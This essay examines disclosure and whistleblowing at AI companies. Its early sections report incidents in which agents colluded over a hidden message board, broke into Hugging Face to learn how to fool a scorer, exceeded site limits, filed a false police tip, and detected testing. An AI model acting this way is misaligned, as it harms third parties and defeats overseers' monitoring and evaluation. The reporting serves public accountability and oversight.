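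OpenAI's account includes facts that embarrass the company. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity crashed the server in early July, the people who handled the outage did not understand why this mattered. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. OpenAI concedes that it should have acted sooner on some of the early signals. It had also left its chain-of-thought monitors off during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. At Boeing, too, people made decisions without knowledge that others in the company had.

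OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate what the agents had done. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment from the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

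The investigators also explained more clearly why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's summary calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, but also describes a second motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that this second motive mattered more, and that the agents mainly wanted to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they assumed in their chains of thought that the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The difference in motive matters for judging the danger, because a model that falsifies its records to fool an examiner is harder to supervise than one that looks up the answers.

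OpenAI limited what the investigators could examine. They looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded the incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the company's investigation and repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions, including one about how OpenAI had trained and used the model behind most of the attack.

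The volume of data was also a problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, so they relied on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

Forlini also noticed that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents, though Wijk and colleagues describe its main instruction, to use one specified weakness and no other. Outsiders can still check this incident better than most, because Hugging Face had its own records and published a more technical account than OpenAI's, with lines of code, four weeks earlier.

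### Anthropic's search of its own records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began to search their transcripts. It reported three incidents, the earliest from April. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch. A wider search found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January, which Anthropic disclosed in September, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. Anthropic seems to have missed the January case because nobody had looked, and there is no public evidence that anyone at the company had hidden it.

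On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, on unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites. It describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish a task. In one case, a university's public tool returned an error, so Claude found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there. Models also submitted real government forms and obtained data that a public body charged for. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the cases.

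On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form with a false tip, posing as someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" nearby. The page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in or share personal information, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

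Anthropic found Claude's false tip on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, two days before it published the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam and did not know an AI model had written it, so they would probably never have found out if Anthropic had said nothing. They still called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all the cases in the report minimal, but outsiders would struggle to confirm this because most of the organisations involved asked not to be named, and Anthropic agreed.

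| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised message between OpenAI agents | 12 May | Late May, by one team | 5 August, at a security conference |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | OpenAI's role on 21 July, full report on 26 August |
| Claude's break-in during a cybersecurity test | January | After the first search in July | September |
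| Claude's false tip to the police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

For the Hugging Face attack, the January break-in and the police tip, most of the delay before the first announcement came before the company had noticed anything. But people at OpenAI knew part of what happened in May about ten weeks before the public did. OpenAI had little to gain from silence about the Hugging Face attack because the victim was already talking about it, whereas the earlier messages had no such victim. The table can only include incidents that the companies found and chose to disclose, so it may make them look quicker to disclose than they are.

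### Disputes over unpublished research

Staff have accused Meta, Google and OpenAI of holding back research, and the evidence is strongest against Meta. On 9 September 2025, two of its former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had obstructed research into harm to children using its virtual-reality products. Sattizahn described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. According to Sattizahn, a manager then ordered the researchers to delete the recording.

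Current and former Meta employees gave Congress internal documents. Based on those documents, The Washington Post reported that Meta's lawyers had suggested involving lawyers in sensitive studies so that legal privilege would protect the research, as tobacco companies had done.

Meta called the accusations nonsense and said they relied on selectively leaked documents. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies by its virtual-reality division on subjects including the safety of young people. It also said that privacy law can require it to delete data about children under 13 that was collected without a parent's consent, which could explain the deleted recording. The number of approved studies is a weaker answer, because a company can approve many studies and still interfere with the awkward ones. The accusation is supported by documents and named witnesses, but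 it concerns virtual reality, not the risks of advanced AI models.

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru concerned a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote it with colleagues and outside academics. The paper discussed the models' energy use, the biases they absorb from text and how easily readers mistake their output for understanding. In late 2020 Google asked Gebru and her co-authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for staying at the company. Google treated her message as a resignation, but she said Google had fired her.

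Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, defended the decision in an email he later made public. He wrote that the paper had arrived for review a day before its deadline and ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. These could be fair criticisms of a draft, but making them is the job of journal and conference reviewers. That December, Reuters reported, based on internal messages and interviews, that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light.

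Both sides agree that Google would not put its name to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* and dispute only the reason. Documents and named witnesses support the charge that Google tried to stop publication. But the paper was published in March 2021, and much of it reviewed research that was already public, so the public lost far less than it did when Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw his paper.

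The charge against OpenAI has the weakest support. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left the company in September 2025 and wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* repeats this from WIRED, which relied on unnamed sources. Those sources also said that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms and that at least one other member of the team had left. OpenAI denied the charge and said the team's work covers economic disruption as well as benefits.

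The public knows Cunningham's words only through anonymous sources, and the reports did not identify a finished study that OpenAI had blocked. A manager who asks for fewer papers on job losses may be shaping research without suppressing any particular result. That would be hard to prove even with the company's files, because the missing studies would never have been done.

Miles Brundage, a former colleague who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, described the company's publishing limits under his own name in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (October 2024). He thought it reasonable for a company to impose some limits and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him, and he wanted more freedom to publish. His account makes Cunningham's complaint more believable but doesn't confirm that OpenAI buried bad news.

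### Money and access for outside researchers

The tobacco companies also influenced research that they did not carry out themselves. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the tobacco industry's methods with those of large technology companies. It argues that both industries funded academic work to look responsible, to influence universities and the questions that scientists ask, and to find academics who might be useful to them. It also reports that, among computer scientists at four leading North American universities whose funding could be traced, most had received money from large technology companies.

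This shows that the money was widespread, but not that it changed anyone's results. Technology companies fund a lot of computer science unrelated to the safety of their products, and a grant for faster chips is hardly comparable with a study that tobacco lawyers ordered for a trial. The comparison would be stronger if researchers who took the money reached more favourable conclusions than those who did not, but a list of funders cannot show whether they did.

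For outside researchers, access to a company may now matter more than its money. METR refused payment for the Hugging Face investigation but could not have done it without OpenAI's transcripts, computers and staff, who answered its questions. Later that year OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that partly concerned their communication with METR. In June 2026 the company opened its Economic Research Exchange, which selects outside economists to study the effects of AI through projects with OpenAI (OpenAI, 2026). The programme partly answers Cunningham's complaint, but an economist whose next project depends on the company's data has a reason to soften criticism of it.

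### What outsiders can check

Anyone can test a model that is on sale, so a company would struggle to hide a common fault in one for long. Independent researchers can try the blackmail scenario on a released version of Claude without Anthropic's permission. They can also examine the raw evidence that is occasionally published. After one of the break-ins, Anthropic published the transcript of a test in which Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even when the researchers made it clearer that the target was real.

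Companies select most of the evidence about their internal tests that reaches the public. Anthropic, for instance, said that in one sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. Nobody outside the company can tell from a single week whether that percentage is typical. Anthropic also did not give investors its total spending on safety research.

Unreleased models are harder still to examine. OpenAI never released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and has cut off access to it. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Outsiders also cannot count incidents that a company has not found, or has found but not disclosed.

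The companies themselves may lack some of the missing knowledge. Anthropic warned in its draft filing that models may detect when someone is testing them, which places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model behaved well only under observation, the company would publish a reassuring system card without suppressing anything.

On the present evidence, "suppressed science" fairly describes what Meta's former researchers allege. It partly fits Google, which tried to stop a paper and failed. It does not fit what AI companies say about extinction. Tobacco companies publicly denied a danger that their scientists privately accepted, and AI company leaders have not done that. Whether AI companies conceal particular results is an open question. It took lawsuits to answer that question for the tobacco industry, and none has exposed an AI company's safety research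 on a similar scale. For now, employees are best placed to notice omissions, such as the technical staff at Anthropic who can compare the published risk report with the full one.

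## What AI employees may say: exit agreements and whistleblower law

An employee who notices that a company has left something out of its safety reports must also be free to say so. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to take back equity they had already earned if they refused. It has since dropped the demand, but US law still gives little protection to someone who warns about an AI danger when no rule has been broken.

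### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

New OpenAI staff accepted an equity agreement that required anyone who left to sign a general release within 60 days. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, and employees who noticed the requirement could reasonably have expected nothing more. OpenAI's (2024) exit papers went much further.

The exit documents were a letter and a contract. The letter repeated the 60-day condition for keeping vested equity. The contract, headed "General Release", became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that one person asked for another week to review it and was told the signature was due in seven days.

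Employees who signed gave up their legal claims against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law lets people waive them. They also agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about the company, its directors or its investors to anyone. This ban had no end date. It applied to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a former employee could have argued that it allowed honest, factual criticism. But they would have had to persuade a private arbitrator, pay half the cost of the arbitration and, if they lost, pay OpenAI's legal fees as well.

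Employees also promised to keep the contract's terms confidential "now and forever". They could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser and their immediate family, but were liable if any of those people told someone else. Anyone who heard a former employee speak mildly about OpenAI therefore could not tell whether that person was content or was bound by the contract.

If OpenAI proved a breach, it could claim damages and take back whatever the employee had received under the contract, which was only permission to keep their vested equity. Companies usually offer extra severance pay for a departing employee's silence, but OpenAI offered people something they thought they already owned. OpenAI's agreement also restricted more speech than Jeffrey Wigand's confidentiality agreement with Brown & Williamson, because it covered opinions about public facts.

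### OpenAI's powers over vested equity

OpenAI staff held their equity as units in a holding company. Under the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which chief executive Sam Altman signed on 10 April, leavers who did not sign a release within 60 days lost all their units and had to return any payments they had received on them since leaving. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI may have used that wording to justify expanding a promise not to sue into a promise not to criticise the company.

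Employees who signed could still lose their equity. OpenAI could remove a holder if it decided in good faith that keeping them would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and could then cancel their units. It could also buy out a former employee at fair market value at any time. Piper described the power to cancel as applying to anyone OpenAI dismissed, but the wording is somewhat narrower, since dismissal alone does not trigger that power. Still, OpenAI could plausibly have called a damaging public statement materially adverse.

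OpenAI could also apply pressure more quietly, through its control over share sales. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so employees could normally sell only in tender offers, occasional sales arranged by the company. OpenAI decided who could take part, how much they could sell and at what price. Piper reported that one former employee consulted a lawyer and refused to sign, and that OpenAI then sent him papers saying that people who did not sign could not join future sales. Under those terms, he would have kept equity worth a fortune on paper but been unable to turn it into cash.

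### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. TIME valued the equity he risked losing at about $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated on the forum LessWrong that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are roughly right, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $350,000.

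He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he did not yet know what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a little. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied, so by refusing he kept only the freedom to give opinions and discuss public facts.

That was a high price for a right he might never have used, and Kokotajlo said he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Most departing employees signed. Anyone who refused would have borne the whole cost, while most of the benefit would have gone to the public. The secrecy clause also made it hard to find out whether anyone else had refused. simeon_c suggested that donors reimburse people who refused to sign. Another participant thought the money would be better spent on a lawsuit, since a ruling that OpenAI could not take vested equity would help every former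 employee at once.

### The exposure in May 2024

Piper revealed the ban and its secrecy on 17 May 2024, in a report that the programmer and AI writer Simon Willison quoted on his website. The next day, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would remove the clause from its exit papers. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote, according to Business Insider.

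On 22 May Piper published the documents, including the company agreement with Altman's signature. Gizmodo took them as a sign that Altman knew about the terms. They give good reason for suspicion, but chief executives sign many long agreements drafted by lawyers, and the signature proves only that he could have known. It is harder to believe that the leadership as a whole was unaware. The exit letter named Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and the release was in the name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month before Piper's report, yet Piper found the old terms in documents from as late as 29 April. OpenAI also could not easily present the threat to take back vested equity as routine. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called it "egregious and unusual".

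On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his equity. OpenAI also released most former employees from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

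It was still difficult to tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from around the end of that month, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had publicly confirmed their release. Some of the people on its list worked on AI policy or tested models for governments. Some of those who hadn't confirmed a release may have been released too and seen no reason to announce it. One former employee wrote in the comments that OpenAI had released them from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep the ban secret, so they needed the company's permission to mention either.

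In its emails, OpenAI told some recipients that it was releasing them from the ban, and others that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is a weaker promise. Under the original contract, only a document signed by both sides could change the terms. A court would probably be reluctant to let OpenAI sue someone who had relied on its written assurance, but nobody has tested this. OpenAI also said that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change, but it did not promise never to exclude a critic.

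Beth Barnes of METR, who had signed the release when she left OpenAI, wrote in the same discussion that fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. Lawyers had since told her that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. She thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements and informal pressures did more to discourage criticism. For example, a company could stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on its staff. If she is right, larger obstacles to criticism remained after non-disparagement clauses were removed.

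Current employees also have unvested equity to lose. Fortune (2026) reported that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged $1.5 million per employee. Under the 2023 agreement, a grant vested over four years, with a quarter vesting after the first year and the rest in equal monthly instalments. If the company dismissed an employee 18 months into a $4 million grant, the employee would keep $1.5 million and lose $2.5 million, even without having signed a promise of silence.

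### The complaint to the SEC and Anthropic's own clauses

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. The SEC pays rewards for tips that lead to large penalties, and its rules forbid anyone, including private companies, from impeding people who want to contact it. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal regulators, and to waive any reward.

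The 2024 release supports this only in part. It allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency. But another clause, which did not mention regulators, forbade them to disclose proprietary information without written consent from the chief operating officer. A lawyer could have reconciled the two, but an employee reading the contract alone, with a week to sign, might not have risked going to a regulator. The release also made employees waive money from claims that an agency brought on their behalf. It is unclear whether this included SEC rewards, which the government pays. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards.

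OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June, about two weeks after Piper's first report. He said that people who had signed were free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said that Anthropic had never made vested equity depend on silence, an important difference from OpenAI. But he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention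 them, so at Anthropic, too, outsiders could have mistaken silence required by contract for contentment.

These changes were voluntary, and other technology companies still enforce such contracts. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a critical book about the company, Facebook used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. Transformer describes her appearing on a London stage in late 2025 and miming sealed lips whenever the conversation approached the subject of Facebook.

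### Dangers that break no law

A whistleblower law can override a contract, but the United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), federal law protects private-sector staff only when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. Most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of lawbreaking. Federal civil servants have broader protection, which covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law.

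Whistleblower law leaves a wide gap in AI because legislators have written few rules about what a developer may build. An employee who reports that a company lied to investors about its safety tests is reporting fraud. If the company is honest with investors but runs a model that its own staff cannot reliably contain, there may be no violation to report. The 2024 "right to warn" letter raised this problem.

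California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, also protects some whistleblowers. A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Congress is considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | Proposed federal act | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
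| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let others obtain the technology | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act |
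| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues who can deal with the problem | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people inside the company | The employer and public authorities, or the public under certain conditions |
| What they can get after retaliation | A court order against the employer and legal fees | Their job back, double back pay and damages | Compensation under national law, with the employer having to justify the dismissal |

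EU whistleblower protection requires a breach of the law, but a company that ignores a danger may be committing one. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of state law to the government. By adding rules that a company can break, SB 53 may therefore have given some protection to staff its own whistleblower clauses don't cover.

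### One disclosure under each set of rules

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco maintains the servers on which an AI company tests its models' hacking skills. The engineer finds a flaw that would let the models reach the internet, but a manager refuses to postpone the tests. The engineer reports this to a federal agency, and the company fires the engineer. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar case, based on the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and conclude that it is unclear whether current law would protect the employee.

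SB 53's whistleblower clauses probably would not cover an employee who maintains servers, because that job does not obviously involve managing safety risks. They would cover a safety tester who sent the same report, but only if the tester had reasonable cause to believe that the danger came from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so a tester who had accurately predicted it might not have been protected. Either employee would be safer reporting that the company had broken its own published framework, if they had grounds to believe it had.

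Under the federal bill, which Congress has not passed, the engineer's job title would not matter. They could point to a manager who would not fix a particular flaw, which is close to the bill's idea of failing to respond to a danger. They would not need to predict 50 deaths, but they would need to reasonably believe that the danger was substantial. They could take the case to the Department of Labor and, if it was slow to decide, to a federal court.

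If the engineer worked in the company's Paris office and reported to the EU's AI Office, which supervises general AI models, their case would depend heavily on the AI Act. The Act exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market, and the company would argue that this was such a test. Even if the engineer was wrong about the law, they could still be protected if they had reasonable grounds to think they were reporting a breach. The same engineer in San Francisco could also report to the AI Office, but would struggle to use French employment law to challenge a dismissal in California.

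If the engineer posted the warning online instead, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect them. EU law could protect them if the authorities had failed to act in time or the engineer reasonably believed the public was in imminent danger. The best-known AI insiders, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, addressed the public, so the federal bill would not cover warnings like theirs even if Congress passed it.

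### SB 53's critics and the case for confidentiality

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (December 2025), Winshell reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that its critics had wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which had a broader definition of employees and a lower threshold for protected information. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal test to California's because it suits uncertain risks better. All three want stronger protections, and Koch founded a group that campaigns for them, but their point about the threshold follows from the wording of the law. An employee may see that a safeguard has failed without knowing how many people the failure could hurt.

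"Illusion" is too strong a word for the law as a whole. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, so a California developer could not use an agreement like OpenAI's to keep a safety tester from writing to the attorney general. Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, update them monthly on the company's response, and pass the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. Boeing had no equivalent process for the representative who questioned MCAS in 2016, whose concerns never reached the chief project engineer.

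The federal test also has limits. Iskander Haykel of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, told Transformer that "public health" might cover some catastrophic risks, but that it was less clear whether it would cover more unusual ones, such as a model's power to persuade people. An employee who thinks their company is responding inadequately to a danger would also have to argue what an appropriate response is.

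Companies have reasons for confidentiality unrelated to hiding danger. Transformer describes executives' fears that staff could give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing, or that a company could become unmanageable. In AI, secrecy can also protect the public, since a description of how a model was trained or how it broke out of a test could help someone build or misuse a dangerous system. The federal bill seems to reflect this, because it counts a lapse that could let someone steal AI technology as a danger worth reporting.

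This is a good argument for confidentiality agreements but a poor one for non-disparagement agreements, because someone who calls a company's published safety plan inadequate gives rivals nothing they can use. One commenter on the LessWrong post about OpenAI made the same distinction, supporting contracts that stop people spreading technical insights but not ones that stop them criticising AI companies. There is also less reason to keep secrets from regulators than from the press, because an official can examine a test result without publishing it. California's legislators drew the line between regulators and the press, which protects secrets but leaves the employee dependent on an official who understands the warning and has the power to act on it.

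### The federal bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. They also credit the amendment with extending the protections to contractors. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the original bill as already covering contractors, so the amendment may change less than they suggest. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

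In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. It did not pass, and on 5 November Legal 500 described it as still pending. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters will have to start again unless its protections have already become law through the defence bill or other legislation.

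A whistleblower would have six years to bring a claim under the bill, while aviation workers get 90 days. OpenAI's exit agreement forced such disputes into private arbitration, which the bill would bar. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward. An employee with millions in unvested equity would still have to weigh the certain loss of that equity now against the chance of winning a case later.

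### Which companies publish their reporting policies

For most employees, the first place to raise a concern is inside the company, and whether they do so depends partly on how they expect the company to respond. In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. The publication Transformer found the policy general, with few specific guarantees. Reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if the employee later sued. Most OpenAI staff have no fixed term of employment and could lose future equity if the company dismissed them, so a vague policy may not reassure them much.

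Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its own policy, which would make it the second major AI company to do so. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, did not answer questions about whether they would follow. Koch said an AI company he would not name had sent his group a legal demand to stop its campaign for the publication of such policies.

A published policy lets people compare companies before they join one and lets outsiders spot obvious conflicts of interest, but it cannot show whether anyone uses the reporting channel or whether managers act on the reports. Koch has therefore asked companies to publish how many reports they receive and how they resolve them. When Transformer's article appeared, OpenAI had not committed to this, and it was unclear whether Anthropic would.

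## Departures, public letters and dismissals at AI companies

Despite restrictive contracts and weak legal protection, many AI employees have warned the public since 2023, either by resigning and explaining why or by signing letters with colleagues. OpenAI has also dismissed researchers who say they lost their jobs for raising concerns. A resignation can show that a warning is sincere, especially if leaving costs the person money, but it gives only one person's view. A letter can show how many people agree, though usually on something fairly general. A disputed dismissal gives outsiders little evidence of how dangerous AI is, and somewhat more of what a company will tolerate from its staff.

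### Hinton and Leike

Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models, and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. He left Google in May 2023, after a decade there, to speak freely about the risks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton had believed general AI was decades away and was revising that estimate down, and that he put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20%. Hinton warned about the technology based on his scientific judgement and offered no evidence from inside Google. He did not accuse the company of anything and said at the time that it had acted very responsibly, so it had little to deny. Google replied that it remained committed to a responsible approach.

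Jan Leike criticised OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024. He had co-led its Superalignment team, which studied how to get AI systems to do what people intend (a problem called alignment) once those systems are more capable than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. His most specific complaint was that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

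Leike published no figures, but OpenAI had made its promise publicly, so reporters could look into it. Fortune later reported that the team never got the promised 20%. Sam Altman had replied to Leike that he was right and that the company had a lot more to do. That same week, OpenAI closed the Superalignment team and said it was integrating the group's work more deeply across its research.

By then, Transformer had counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI, two of them reportedly fired. Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo said publicly that they had lost confidence in the company, but most of the others gave no reason. Their exit agreements may have kept them quiet, or they may have found better jobs, so the number of departures is weaker evidence than what Leike and Kokotajlo wrote.

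### Sharma and Hitzig

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, when he wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril". He was referring to AI and several other crises. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same in himself and in society at large. Anthropic had not responded to Gizmodo when it published. Sharma planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026).

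Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. He described no particular decision, so readers cannot tell whether he had watched Anthropic release a model too early or had only seen the compromises people make in any large organisation.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned the same week and was much more specific. She objected in the *New York Times* to the company's plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued that users had confided in the chatbot, creating an unprecedented "archive of human candor" that advertising might tempt the company to exploit. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and not let them influence ChatGPT's answers. Tech Brew reports that Hitzig expected the financial incentives OpenAI was creating to erode these promises, as she thought Facebook's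 promises had eroded.

Hitzig's argument required no inside knowledge, since OpenAI had announced the plan and anyone can consider the incentives. The harm she described is far smaller than extinction, but her prediction is easier to test. Outsiders can compare the advertisements and answers users see with OpenAI's promises, although it is harder to observe how the company uses private conversations.

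### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so he had helped to make models more capable and was not a safety specialist. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and argued that he therefore had nothing to gain by raising the company's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before.

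Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the risks but were in a race they felt they had to win, because they expected any rival to behave less responsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he considered the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not make such decisions alone.

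Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI was on course for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things could already be out of control by the end of 2027. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* carries the interview in Greek. Coxon cited the recent break-ins by AI agents as evidence of danger, and told Axios that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them. Anthropic had made a similar admission to investors.

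He also relied on what colleagues had told him privately. That would normally be hearsay, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger was the researcher who put the risk of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

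Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees worried more the more senior they were. He said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Joe Benton, a third safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". These statements confirmed that some well-placed people at Anthropic hold such fears. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan was more useful than his percentage because it described the state of his own team's work.

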